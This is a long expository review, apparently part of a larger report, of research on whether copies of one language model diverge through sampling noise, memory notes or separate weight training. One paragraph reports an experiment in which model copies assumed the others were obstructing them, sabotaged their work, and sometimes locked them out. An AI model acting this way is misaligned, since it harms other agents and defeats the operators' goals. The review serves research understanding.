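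*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared whole answers, because a model that chooses among fewer next words may still express as many ideas. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. Sixteen answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 with distinct meanings, compared with about 1.8 for the finished models. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62 percent of its variety during supervised fine-tuning on examples from just two other models. A version with broader training data lost 38 percent at that stage and another 23 percent in preference optimization. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent.

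Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing that part did no harm. The finished models' stories were also less varied than the base model's, but an AI judge preferred them more than 97 percent of the time. Turning off the written reasoning did not restore the variety, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the weights. Because the copies share those weights, they all start with it.

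Post-training may only bring out preferences that pretraining had already produced. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a base model on nearly a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt the comparison, and its most common metaphor for time remained the river, at 48 percent. It adopted an implausible example only after five to seven repetitions. A base model with no fine-tuning compared time to a river in 87 percent of its answers when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help." Parikh also found that base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, against 17 percent by chance. If the preferences come from pretraining, a few lines in a memory file may not change them.

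Small choices can still add up over a long task. If two copies have a 95 percent chance of agreeing at each of 20 steps, they agree on all 20 only 36 percent of the time. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents ten times on identical inputs and got between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average, depending on the model. But taking a different sequence of actions once doesn't give an agent a distinct character. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) studied simulated traffic with language models as drivers, where some cars seemed to have their own driving style. It reports that the order of the drivers changed from run to run, so the apparent styles came from sampling noise.

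Notes can change the distribution itself. When Yang and colleagues inserted unexpected text into an answer, the branching factor rose again for a while. Other results suggest that new context mostly replaces one favorite answer with another. Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, and 44 percent of the answers were durian. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The vectors spread out considerably, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could be due to chance.

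Copies with the same notes keep agreeing when their favorite changes, but copies with different notes could end up with different favorites and disagree quite consistently. A narrow distribution limits how much two copies can differ by chance, but not necessarily how much they can differ because of their memories.

### Different notes, same decision

The skeptics' case is therefore stronger if copies choose alike even when their contexts differ. One of Anthropic's experiments comes close to testing this. Three copies of a model each had to move the same software to a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Although their goals were incompatible, the copies reacted alike. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging the others' work. How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent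 of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The weights apparently determined much of how the copies fought over the goals in their instructions. Even so, in some runs one copy locked the others out while they gave up, and the four-hour runs were too short for much memory to build up.

Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, varied the context far more by having a model make choices as each of 2,414 survey respondents in Turkey, using short profiles built from their answers. On average, 69 percent of these characters picked the same option despite their different profiles. When the model estimated the whole population's answers at once, the top option got 36 percent, though such estimates tend to spread opinion too widely. In a firmer comparison with a past election, the largest party won 42.6 percent of the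 real vote and 88 percent of the characters' votes, partly because the profiles lacked the loyalties that decide how people vote.

The profiles did have some effect, though they did not override a strong default. In a flight-booking task, 80 percent of the characters took the cheapest option, but 32 percent of those with high incomes paid for comfort, compared with 7 percent of those with middle incomes. A profile of a few lines also influences an agent less than months of its own notes on how to act.

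*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) uses the term *persona collapse* for cases where one model gets many different personas but the expected differences in behavior disappear. Further training aimed at personas did not undo the collapse. Contact between agents can also reduce differences. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents with the same model but different personas gave scores over five rounds of interaction, and the variance between their scores fell to about half or less in most settings. This short-term effect is separate from the attractor states that researchers look for in much longer interactions.

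A larger test gave copies individual but short histories. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) had 540 agents play a game in groups of four, drawing on a common stock for eight rounds. In one condition, each agent also had its own reserve and dropped out if that reserve ran out. Afterwards, the agents stated how much they would take for each amount the others might take. By these answers, 92 percent of the Claude agents, 95 percent of the Nova agents and all of the Llama agents belonged to the same cooperative type. None was a free rider, whereas about 30 percent of people are in a comparable test. Thirteen of the 60 Claude agents with a reserve also made the same mistake, going bankrupt because they took slightly less than they needed to survive.

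Downes and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in the game. Every agent always received the full amount it asked for, and this never left less for the others, so agents had nothing to gain by free riding. The human figure also comes from a different game. The uniformity is still striking, but the experiment can't show how the agents would behave in a real conflict of interest.

Downes and colleagues attribute the uniformity to what language models learn to do. A model trained to predict text has nothing at stake in the events it describes, so it follows the script the situation suggests. Giving an agent a reserve that can run out puts a changing number in its context, and the agent may react to that number, but its weights stay the same whatever happens to it. The researchers propose training agents in situations where interests really conflict, so that the consequences change the model's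 weights.

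## The view that lasting difference needs learning in the weights

Downes and colleagues want consequences to change an agent's weights. A third view holds that copies can become deeply different only through such changes, with each copy training on its own experience. On this view, notes are a weak basis for a distinct character. An operator can delete them or copy them into another agent, the harness may never retrieve them, and the model may ignore them even when they are retrieved. Changed weights affect how the model reads everything, including its own notes.

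Suppose A and B have trained separately and now have weights $\theta^A$ and $\theta^B$. Emptying both notebooks no longer guarantees that they act alike, because it can still be true that

$$P(a \mid \theta^A, c, M_0, x) \neq P(a \mid \theta^B, c, M_0, x)$$

Giving A all of B's notes doesn't turn A into B either, so it now takes an experiment to learn what a full reset or transplant does.

An early form of the idea comes from forum debates about running many copies of the first AI system as capable as a person. *How large of an army could you make* estimates that in 2050 the computing power needed to train such a system could run about a million copies, each at 100 times human speed. One objection was that every person learns from a tiny, unique part of the available information, while the copies would all have trained on nearly the same data. A million of them might be no more creative than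 one system with more computing power. The reply was that the copies could keep learning, each from different data and problems, and that a model trained to use an external memory might be enough, without further changes to its weights.

### How an agent can train on its own experience

Training works by small corrections. A program measures the model's error on an example, calculates how each weight contributed to it, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it (a *gradient step*). Changing all the weights separately for every agent would mean storing a full model for each one. Researchers often train an *adapter* instead, a small set of extra weights, and leave the rest frozen. The common type, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

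$$W_i = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B_i A_i$$

All agents share $W_0$, while agent $i$ has its own $B_i$ and $A_i$. The rank $r$ sets how thin these two matrices are, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has almost 17 million numbers. At rank 8, $B_i$ and $A_i$ together have 65,536, about 0.4 percent as many.

An operator can delete or copy an adapter file as easily as a notebook, so the better argument for learning in the weights is that a loaded adapter affects every answer the model gives. A note has no effect until the harness retrieves it.

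The agent also needs something to train on. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had the model write its own training data, in a system called SEAL:

1. The model reads a passage and writes down several things that follow from it.
2. A program trains an adapter on these statements.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. If its answers improve, further training makes the model more likely to write statements of that kind.

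Accuracy on such questions rose from 33.5 to 47.0 percent. SEAL suggests how chance could affect the weights, though it did not study diverging copies. Two copies can read the same passage, write down different implications, and so train on different texts. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a *self-edit* more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system updates itself, which could include rewriting the harness.

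### A hundred agents with their own adapters

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, gave every agent its own adapter. Their system, LifeMem, simulates survey respondents. Each of its 100 agents represented a real participant in Understanding Society, a British study that interviews the same people about once a year. The researchers used 15 rounds of interviews, from 2009 to 2024.

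All the adapters started as copies of one untrained adapter, which had no effect on the model's answers. In each round, LifeMem did the following for every agent:

1. It took the new life events from the respondent's answers, such as a change of job or a health problem.
2. It turned each event into two training examples. One paired the survey question with the person's answer. The other paired a statement about "you" with the same statement in the first person.
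3. It added examples from up to four of the agent's older events, chosen at random. This is *replay*, which helps to keep new training from wiping out what the adapter learned earlier.
4. It trained the adapter on all these examples, going through them twice.
5. It saved the adapter and stored the new events as text.

For each batch $\mathcal B$ of examples, training tried to minimize

$$\mathcal L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{z \in \mathcal B} w_z\,\ell(z) + \gamma \lVert \Theta - \Theta^{\text{before}} \rVert^2$$

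Here $\ell(z)$ is the error on example $z$, and $w_z$ is 1 for new examples and 0.5 for replayed ones. The last term, with $\gamma = 0.01$, penalizes large changes in the adapter's weights $\Theta$ from their values before the round.

To answer a new question, such as whether the person would prefer to move house, the agent used its adapter, a fixed demographic profile, and the five most relevant events from its text memory. Wang and colleagues then compared the spread of the agents' answers with that of the real respondents. They also ran versions without the adapters and without the text memory. The table gives the KL divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, where lower is better:

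| Model | Text memory only | Adapters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.09 | 4.76 | 3.45 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.85 | 2.44 | 1.97 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.42 | 3.28 | 2.69 |

Adapters alone beat text alone on all three models, and combining them worked best. For variety within demographic groups, however, text alone came closer to the human data on Llama and Qwen, while adapters alone came closer on Ministral. Retrieving more events helped at first on Llama, but the measures stopped improving consistently beyond about 20 events.

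The KL figures describe the whole group of agents. They wouldn't change if two agents swapped all their answers, so they don't measure whether each agent became more like its own respondent. They also aren't evidence that identical agents diverged, since these agents had different profiles and received different life histories from the start.

The adapters themselves started out identical. When Wang and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions, they began in a tight cluster and spread further apart over the 15 rounds. But one would expect this from training on different data, and a distance between weights does not show a difference in behavior. A stronger test would be to give all 100 adapters the same profile and no notes, then check whether their answers still differed.

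### Eaters and cleaners

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, started with more similar agents and observed their behavior directly. In the game Cleanup, seven agents share a river and an orchard. Apples regrow only while the river is clean enough, so somebody has to clean it, but agents earn points only by eating apples.

The agents ran on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights and chose actions from a menu, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch. Each had its own adapter. In every training round they played four games, and all seven agents received the same score for a game, based on the team's total $R_k$:

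$$\hat A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the four totals and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Training made each agent's choices from above-average games more likely and those from below-average games less likely. If one agent happened to clean during a good game while another happened to eat, the same score pushed the first toward cleaning and the second toward eating.

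After training, three agents ate, three cleaned and ate nothing, and one helper hardly moved. Nobody had assigned these roles. The team averaged 93 apples per game. When all seven agents trained one shared adapter instead, they behaved alike and averaged 0.1 apples. Some training rounds reached about 55 apples, but the gains didn't last, because updates from eating and cleaning kept changing the same weights.

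Separate adapters alone were not enough to produce lasting differences. In another version, where the agents wrote out their actions freely instead of choosing from the menu, all seven ate apples, and the agent that ate the most changed from game to game.

This is the best evidence here that separate training can produce different behavior from one base model, but it doesn't show that specialization requires separate weights. Mao and Perrault did not test agents that shared weights but kept separate notes, and the villagers in *Project Sid* took up different jobs despite having the same weights. The role split in Cleanup comes from a single training run, and the adapters' random starting values helped decide which agent took which role, so experience was not the only thing that set the agents apart.

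A cooking game in the same study shows that an agent's role can be a poor guide to what it has learned. One cook did nearly all the work while the other chose to wait 72 percent of the time. Yet each cook delivered soup when placed in the kitchen alone. The idle cook had also learned the job, and seemed like a different kind of agent only when its partner was there.

### What it means to change the same weights

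Another experiment compared the changed weights directly. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate six programs, including the slide editor LibreOffice Impress and the mathematics program KAlgebra. An agent explored a program, practiced on tasks generated by another model, and received a reward when an automatic judge classified its attempt as successful.

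Training changed only about 20 percent of the weights by more than 0.00001. Xue and colleagues then compared the agent trained on Impress with agents trained on the other programs. Of the weights that had changed significantly, 35 to 45 percent were the same ones in both agents. They did not compare the other agents with one another.

That is more overlap than chance would produce. If each agent had changed a random 20 percent of its weights, about 20 percent of the weights changed in one would also have changed in the other. Xue and colleagues suggest that the programs require some of the same skills, which would also explain why practice on one often helped with others. But some weights may change easily whatever the task. Comparing two agents trained on the same program with different random seeds would help separate these explanations.

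The 35 to 45 percent overlap counts only which weights changed, not by how much or in which direction, so it doesn't measure how alike the agents were. A weight that went up in one agent and down in the other still counts as shared. Two agents could also change quite different weights and end up behaving the same way.

Success rates say more about what came to differ. These are for agents that started from the same model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B:

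| Further training | Impress tasks solved | KAlgebra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1% | 10.8% |
| On Impress | 40.7% | 12.9% |
| On KAlgebra | 30.8% | 28.0% |

The two trained agents clearly had different skills, but these tests didn't measure whether they also differed in caution or candor.

### An agent that edits its own weights

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changed its own weights without gradient steps. During the "day" it did household tasks in a text simulation. At "night" it read its records, wrote code to edit its weights, and compared the edited version with the unedited one on the same practice tasks. It kept an edit only after a further check on tasks it had not used that night.

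Most attempts failed. The version with 27 billion weights kept one edit in four nights. The 9-billion and 4-billion versions had one night each and kept no edits. The 2-billion version solved too few tasks to begin.

The successful edit dealt with a bad habit. The agent often reasoned for so long that it reached the length limit before taking any action. It looked for a pattern in its internal states that separated short replies from replies cut off at the limit, and expressed this pattern as a direction $u$. It then changed one of the model's 1,184 blocks of weights:

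$$W \leftarrow W + 10\,uu^{\top}W$$

This made the block's output along $u$ eleven times as strong. On new tasks, the share of steps without an action fell from 45.9 to 39.5 percent, and the share of tasks completed rose from 41.6 to 45.2 percent. Steps without an action became rarer in 98 percent of the tasks, and the agent also improved in rooms where it had never practiced.

A small change to the weights can thus affect behavior very widely, as proponents of the third view claim. But self-editing need not make copies diverge. The habit was already in the published weights, so every copy would start with it, and several copies might well find similar remedies. Fan and colleagues followed a single agent, so they could not test whether copies would diverge.

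### Forgetting, instability and cost

Learning in the weights can fade too. *Continual Learning Exam* recounts how researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned earlier, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Further training could therefore erase a character that an agent had acquired through training.

Xue and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting, and their agents mostly kept or improved their scores on programs they were not currently training on. But gains from training on one program could shrink after training on others. The UI-TARS agent originally solved 31.1 percent of Impress tasks. It solved 40.7 percent after training on Impress, but only 33.9 percent after further training on KAlgebra and then on the spreadsheet program Calc. An agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B lost less, falling from 39.2 to 37.3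 percent after training on four more programs.

Self-training can also go wrong during training. Zweiger and colleagues tried two standard reinforcement-learning methods, found them unstable, and switched to a simpler one that trains only on successful self-edits. In the household experiment, the 4-billion-parameter version ran 15 tests of its edits, and 14 of the results were clearly against them. An agent without such tests could easily make itself worse.

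The resources needed to update an agent's weights vary widely. LifeMem took 2.63 seconds to update one agent's adapter after a round of interviews. Training a computer-use agent took eight high-end graphics processors, plus about $138 per program to generate tasks and judge results. Training thousands of copies the second way soon becomes expensive. A skill library can instead keep what an agent has learned without changing its weights.

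### Merging what the copies learn

An operator who pays for training may prefer to share the results among copies. *AGIs as collectives* argues that copies working on new knowledge would be more efficient if they shared it. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a company copying its best AI engineers, along with their skills and tacit knowledge, which spreads the cost of training over thousands of copies. In forum debates, some people say the main advantage of copies is that they can all receive the same training update at once, much faster than people can teach each other. They concede that such a uniform workforce might share blind spots, and suggest dividing it into specialists.

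The most direct way to merge the copies' learning is to train one model on all their experience and replace every copy with it. The copies then have identical weights again, and only their notes and surroundings can still differ. New differences in the weights can build up only until the next merge.

How much merging hurts performance depends on whether the agents' lessons are compatible. The shared adapter in Cleanup was in effect a continuous merge, because all seven agents' decisions trained the same weights. This ruined the division of labor. But in Commons Harvest, another apple-gathering game in that study, agents didn't need different roles to collect apples. They collected 90 with the shared adapter, compared with 96 with separate ones.

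The results for the computer-use agents were similar, although a single agent learned the programs one after another and no separate copies were merged. After training on five programs, the Qwen agent did slightly to moderately worse on each than the agent trained only on that program. Its average over all six programs was still higher, at 31.7 percent compared with 28.8 percent for the best single-program agents. An operator therefore has a good reason to merge copies to get one versatile model, but a reason to keep them separate if they need opposite roles.

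These agents with separately trained weights are all research systems. *Continual Learning Exam* describes two commercial agents, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, as learning through predefined memory and skill workflows that give the agent some choice about what to keep. Other products may train each copy's weights separately.

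## Whether chance alone drives identical agents apart

Copies of one model can diverge even if they do the same work in the same surroundings and are never trained further, because a program picks each of their words partly at random. It is disputed whether these small differences last. They should grow if separate histories turn agents into distinct individuals, and mostly fade if the weights determine most of what an agent does. Simple mathematical models allow both outcomes, depending on how an agent's past influences its later choices.

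### How one token can change a history

For every token it could produce next, a model calculates a score $z_i$. The sampling program turns the scores into probabilities, using a setting called *temperature*, $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the token with the highest score, and a high temperature spreads it out. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates this effect for an invented customer-service agent handling a refund dispute. The agent has four possible actions, each a single token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last column below gives the chance that two copies choose the same action, calculated from the paper's probabilities.

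| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny the request | Two copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 76% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 47% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 32% |

A different token may only change the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can lead an agent to make a different tool call and so get a different observation. For example, one copy of a customer service agent might look up an order and find that the parcel left the warehouse late, while the other asks the customer a question and gets an angry reply. From then on, the two copies have different contexts, so the probabilities of their next tokens also differ.

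An experimenter can remove this kind of chance. The "random" numbers come from a formula that computes a fixed sequence from a starting value, the *seed*. Two copies with the same seed, context and numerical conditions make the same choices. But Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page or database entry from changing, and copies with the same seed can still diverge if they read different things.

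### Different answers at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero should remove sampling. The formula would then divide by zero, so the program instead takes the token with the highest score (*greedy decoding*). Even with greedy decoding, identical requests can get different answers.

The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that these differences in the last digits can change which token scores highest when two scores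 are very close.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* blog, Horace He and colleagues ran the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. According to msuiche, in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, the model was Qwen3-235B, and the completions matched for 102 tokens before they diverged. When the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. Willison (2025) quotes the post's main explanation, that batch size varies with server load. An agent's next action can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server.

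A larger batch does not necessarily cause a larger change. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through the small model Qwen3-8B alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of 8, the answer changed from the 58th token on, but in batches of 32 and 128 it stayed the same. Because the test used only one prompt, it shows that the effect can happen but not how often. Hardware also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and found that greedy decoding gave different answers across them. In models that reason at length, a small rounding difference near the start could lead to a different chain of thought. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers made the answers more reproducible.

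Operators can avoid this randomness by accepting slower inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a reproducible mode for SGLang, a program for serving models. The mode is about 34 percent slower on average, and it accepts a seed for each request, so it also works at temperatures above zero. With it, identical agents could stay identical if their environments did too. Most services don't run this way, so identical agents on them will eventually diverge.

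### Three ways for small accidents to add up

The fact that two copies diverge doesn't determine how far apart they end up. Three textbook processes illustrate the range of possibilities, though none is a realistic model of an agent.

If the two coding agents instead have identical users, an urn can model each agent's choices. Each urn starts with one ball marked "test first" and one marked "fix first". For every bug, the agent draws a ball, takes the marked action, and puts the ball back *with another of the same kind*. The extra ball stands for a note that makes the same choice more likely next time. After one "test first", the chance of another is two in three.

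This process, called a Pólya urn, can give identical copies different, lasting habits through early luck alone. After 98 bugs the urn holds 100 balls, and the number marked "test first" is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 99. In about half of all copies, one habit has more than three quarters of the balls. By then each new ball hardly changes the mixture, so a copy with 80 percent of its balls marked "test first" will typically stay within about four percentage points of that level, however long it runs.

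The urn's starting contents, which represent whatever the weights already favor, strongly affect how far the copies diverge. With one ball of each kind, the copies' final shares have a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. With 50 of each kind, it is only 5, because the first few draws have little effect. With stronger feedback, where a habit's chance of recurring rises more than in proportion to its share, each copy eventually settles entirely on one habit, and chance determines which.

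In a *random walk*, the past neither reinforces itself nor fades. Suppose some measure of caution changes a little every day by a random amount with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and each change is permanent. After $t$ days, the variance across copies is

$$V_t = t\,s^2$$

The typical distance from the starting point is the square root of this, which is $10s$ after 100 days and $20s$ after 400, so the copies keep spreading out, but more slowly over time.

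The third process adds a pull toward a fixed level, such as the model's default disposition. Let $x_t$ be the agent's distance from that level. Each day the agent loses a fraction $k$ of the distance and receives a new random change $\varepsilon_t$ with variance $s^2$:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Multiplying a quantity by $1-k$ multiplies its variance by $(1-k)^2$. Once the spread has settled, the variance must be the same before and after a step, so $V = (1-k)^2 V + s^2$, which gives

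$$V = \frac{s^2}{1-(1-k)^2}$$

For $k = 0.1$ this is about $5.3s^2$, so the copies typically stay within $2.3s$ of the default no matter how long they run. With a pull of only 1 percent a day ($k = 0.01$), the variance still levels off at about $50s^2$.

Copies under such a pull nearly always differ when measured, and these temporary differences can look like individuality. With $k = 0.1$, only 12 percent of a copy's current distance from the default remains after 20 days, and new accidents have replaced the rest. So the most cautious copy in March is probably not the most cautious in May.

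These processes are hard to tell apart in a short experiment. After five days the variance is $5s^2$ in the random walk and $3.4s^2$ with the pull, a difference that measurement error could hide. After 50 days it is $50s^2$ compared with $5.3s^2$. A researcher therefore needs many copies, a long run and repeated measurements of the same agents. If the spread keeps growing, the process resembles a random walk. If the spread levels off and the same copies stay at the extremes, the process resembles the urn. If it levels off but the copies at the extremes keep changing, something is pulling them back.

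Different traits of one agent can also follow different processes. Its choice of tools might lock in through its notes while its tone returns to normal after every bad day.

### One society run ten times

Alisch and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this design, simulating the same society ten times for a total of 700 hours. Each time, the fifty agents began with the same personas, empty memories and schedules. They had no task and could decide whether to talk, to whom, and on which of three platforms. All ran on Qwen3.5-122B at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers did not fix the random seeds, so the runs could differ only through sampling and its effect on the timing of the agents' turns.

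Each of the fifty agents in a world has its own persona prompt, so strictly speaking, the copies are the ten versions of each persona across the ten worlds.

The ten worlds turned out much alike as societies. In all of them, the agents communicated widely in the first hours and later kept to a few partners. Of 37 measures of the whole world, such as how tightly the network clusters and how often pairs stop talking, 32 were stable. The test was loose, since it only required a standard deviation across worlds below 71 percent of the mean. Most measures were far below that limit, with a median of 17 percent among the 31 that the researchers plotted. The five that failed, including the tendency to talk to agents from the same region, had means close to zero, so even small variation was large by comparison.

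The agents' relationships varied much more. Alisch and colleagues counted a pair as lasting once the two agents had been in contact in seven consecutive hours. Of the 1,225 possible pairs among fifty agents, an average of 81 became lasting in each world. To test whether the same pairs recurred across worlds, they reshuffled the partners in each world while keeping every agent's number of lasting partners the same. This accounts for how often two sociable agents would pair up by chance.

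| Lasting in at least | Pairs observed | Expected from sociability alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 world | 544 | 549 |
| 2 worlds | 174 | 189 |
| 3 worlds | 56 | 53 |
| 4 worlds | 23 | 12 |
| 5 worlds | 6 | 2 |

Some pairs seem to suit each other, because almost twice as many pairs as expected formed in four or more worlds. But 370 of the 544 pairs lasted in only one world. The counts imply that any two worlds shared, on average, about 9 of their roughly 81 lasting pairs, and sociability alone would produce nearly 8. Each agent started every world with the same persona and an empty memory but ended up with mostly different companions, so its close partners in one world do little to predict its partners in another.

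Even the modest recurrence of particular pairs may be specific to this setup. No pair lasted in four or more of the ten further worlds run with Llama 4 Scout. Three other collections of personas showed no excess recurrence either, but the researchers ran only five worlds with each, too few to detect an effect of this size.

Relationships behaved somewhat like the urn, in that the longer a pair had kept talking, the more likely it was to continue. After seven hours, the chance of another hour was about 90 percent. Past contact may strengthen a tie. But the same pattern would appear if some pairs suited each other from the start, because the others would stop talking early and leave the well-matched pairs.

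First meetings offer better evidence that small accidents matter. The researchers scored the emotions and traits that agents expressed in their messages. Two agents who expressed similar emotions unusually strongly in their first two hours of contact became a lasting pair 1.24 times as often as usual. For similar traits, the figure was 1.30. Similar personalities made almost no difference. The tone of a first conversation depends partly on luck, so luck could decide who becomes close to whom. However, the amount two agents wrote to each other in those first hours was a better predictor of whether they became a lasting pair, and adding tone barely improved the prediction. The link between tone and lasting contact was also absent in the Llama worlds.

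An agent's momentary mood behaved more like the process that is pulled back toward an average. What the agent expressed in one hour predicted how far its later activity would depart from its usual level, but this link halved in strength every 1 to 1.5 hours. A persona's average level of expression was steadier. Personality accounted for significant differences between agents on 199 of 241 traits, such as how extroverted they sounded, but on only 2 of 11 emotions.

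Alisch and colleagues give no figure for how far the ten copies of one persona spread in personality or behavior. Their tests of the saved agents covered 105 measures, so one could calculate the average distance between copies of the same persona at each checkpoint and compare it with the distance between different personas. Without that comparison, the study shows that chance gives copies different companions, but not whether it also makes them differ in personality or behavior.

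### Roles in a simulated village

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, looked for lock-in, where experience at a task gives an agent reason to keep doing it. They ran 18 agents for 30 rounds. Twelve agents were split between two families, and six had no family. In each round the agents discussed who should make which of three goods, and then each decided how to divide its own time. In one version all the agents began with equal skill in all three. The researchers report a *lock-in score* of 0.972 out of 1 for this version, and conclude that stable specialization emerged without central coordination.

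The rules of the simulation already contained the reinforcement, however. After each round, an agent's skill in making a good grew by the share of time it had spent on it:

$$s_{t+1}(r) = s_t(r) + \ell_t(r)$$

Here $s_t(r)$ is the skill in good $r$ and $\ell_t(r)$ is the share of time spent on it. Higher skill raised output for the same time, with diminishing returns. This process is close to drawing from an urn that begins with two balls of each color and gains one ball's worth per round. By the end, five sixths of an agent's total skill came from its own past work. The agents saw their skills when they made plans, so they had an obvious reason to continue as before.

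They also didn't start out identical, even with equal skills. Each received random preferences for the three goods, and the lock-in formula compares the agent's preferences $p$ with its skills $s$:

$$\text{lock-in} = \frac{p \cdot s}{\lVert p \rVert\,\lVert s \rVert}$$

A high score therefore means that agents became good at making what they had wanted from the start. It does not show that luck separated them, because two agents with the same preferences and skills would both score highly.

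An agent can also score high on this scale without specializing. For example, an agent with preferences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 that always divides its time equally scores 0.85. With random preferences like those in the simulation, such agents would average about 0.83. The main model, DeepSeek-V3, clearly exceeded this average, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite roughly matched it at 0.833. In one place the paper instead describes the score as the match between an agent's time and its skills. By that definition, an agent that began with equal skills and always divided its time equally would get a perfect 1.

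When Ji and colleagues removed the parts of the harness that simulate emotions, moral judgments and social ties, DeepSeek's score was still 0.979. They take this as a sign that specialization comes largely from the language model. But the simpler version kept the rule that practice increases skill, which could equally explain the specialization. A test of chance alone would give every agent the same preferences, and a second run with fixed skills would show how much specialization depends on that rule.

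### Groups that agree on a name

Reinforcement between agents can instead make them all alike. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each step, two random agents each chose one of ten letters without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games and wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group.

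Every group settled on a single letter, and groups running three of the four models usually did so by round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, an agent that had matched in its first game kept its letter 99.4 percent of the time, and one that had failed switched 97.3 percent of the time. Each success made a letter more common, which made further successes with it more likely, until no other letter remained. This resembles the urn with disproportionate feedback, except that all the agents share one urn.

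Different runs could end with different letters, so chance made the groups differ from one another while making the members of each group alike. An operator who runs several isolated teams of copies might similarly find that each team develops its own house style. Comparing two agents from the same team would then miss the divergence between teams.

Chance alone did not determine which letter won, though. When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because fresh agents strongly preferred it. With ten letters that did not include A, some letters still won more often than others, even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, whose fresh agents showed no detectable preference among the ten.

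The two-letter version shows that such a bias can come from a preference in the model's weights, in this case for M, that appears only when an agent has something to remember. Fresh copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically the same as an even split. Ashery and colleagues then gave agents short histories that were mirror images of each other. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8 percent of the time. When the letters were swapped throughout, an agent with no preference between them would have chosen Q just as often, but the agent chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time.

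This complicates the use of fresh copies as a baseline. The model responds to many histories by favoring M, so two agents may both drift toward M after different experiences. An observer who had tested the fresh model might wrongly attribute the drift to the agents' particular histories.

A convention could be hard to change once a group had adopted it. The researchers added agents that always played the other letter, and the share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 to 67 percent of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had chosen. These four models are now old, and choosing a letter is much simpler than the work of a long-running agent. Still, the experiment showed that a model's built-in preference can override a shared history. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started out in complete agreement on Q switched to M without any dissenters to persuade them.

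## Whether the difference moves with the memory

In the naming game, a preference in Llama's weights overrode a letter the whole group had agreed on. Memory can also override such preferences. Researchers test what an agent's memory carries by deleting it, giving it to a different agent, or letting a different model read it.

### What each view predicts

In the earlier notation, a *context reset* replaces agent A's memory $M^A$ with the empty $M_0$, a *memory transplant* replaces it with $M^B$, and a *model swap* keeps $M^A$ but changes the weights $\theta$. The three views of divergence predict different results:

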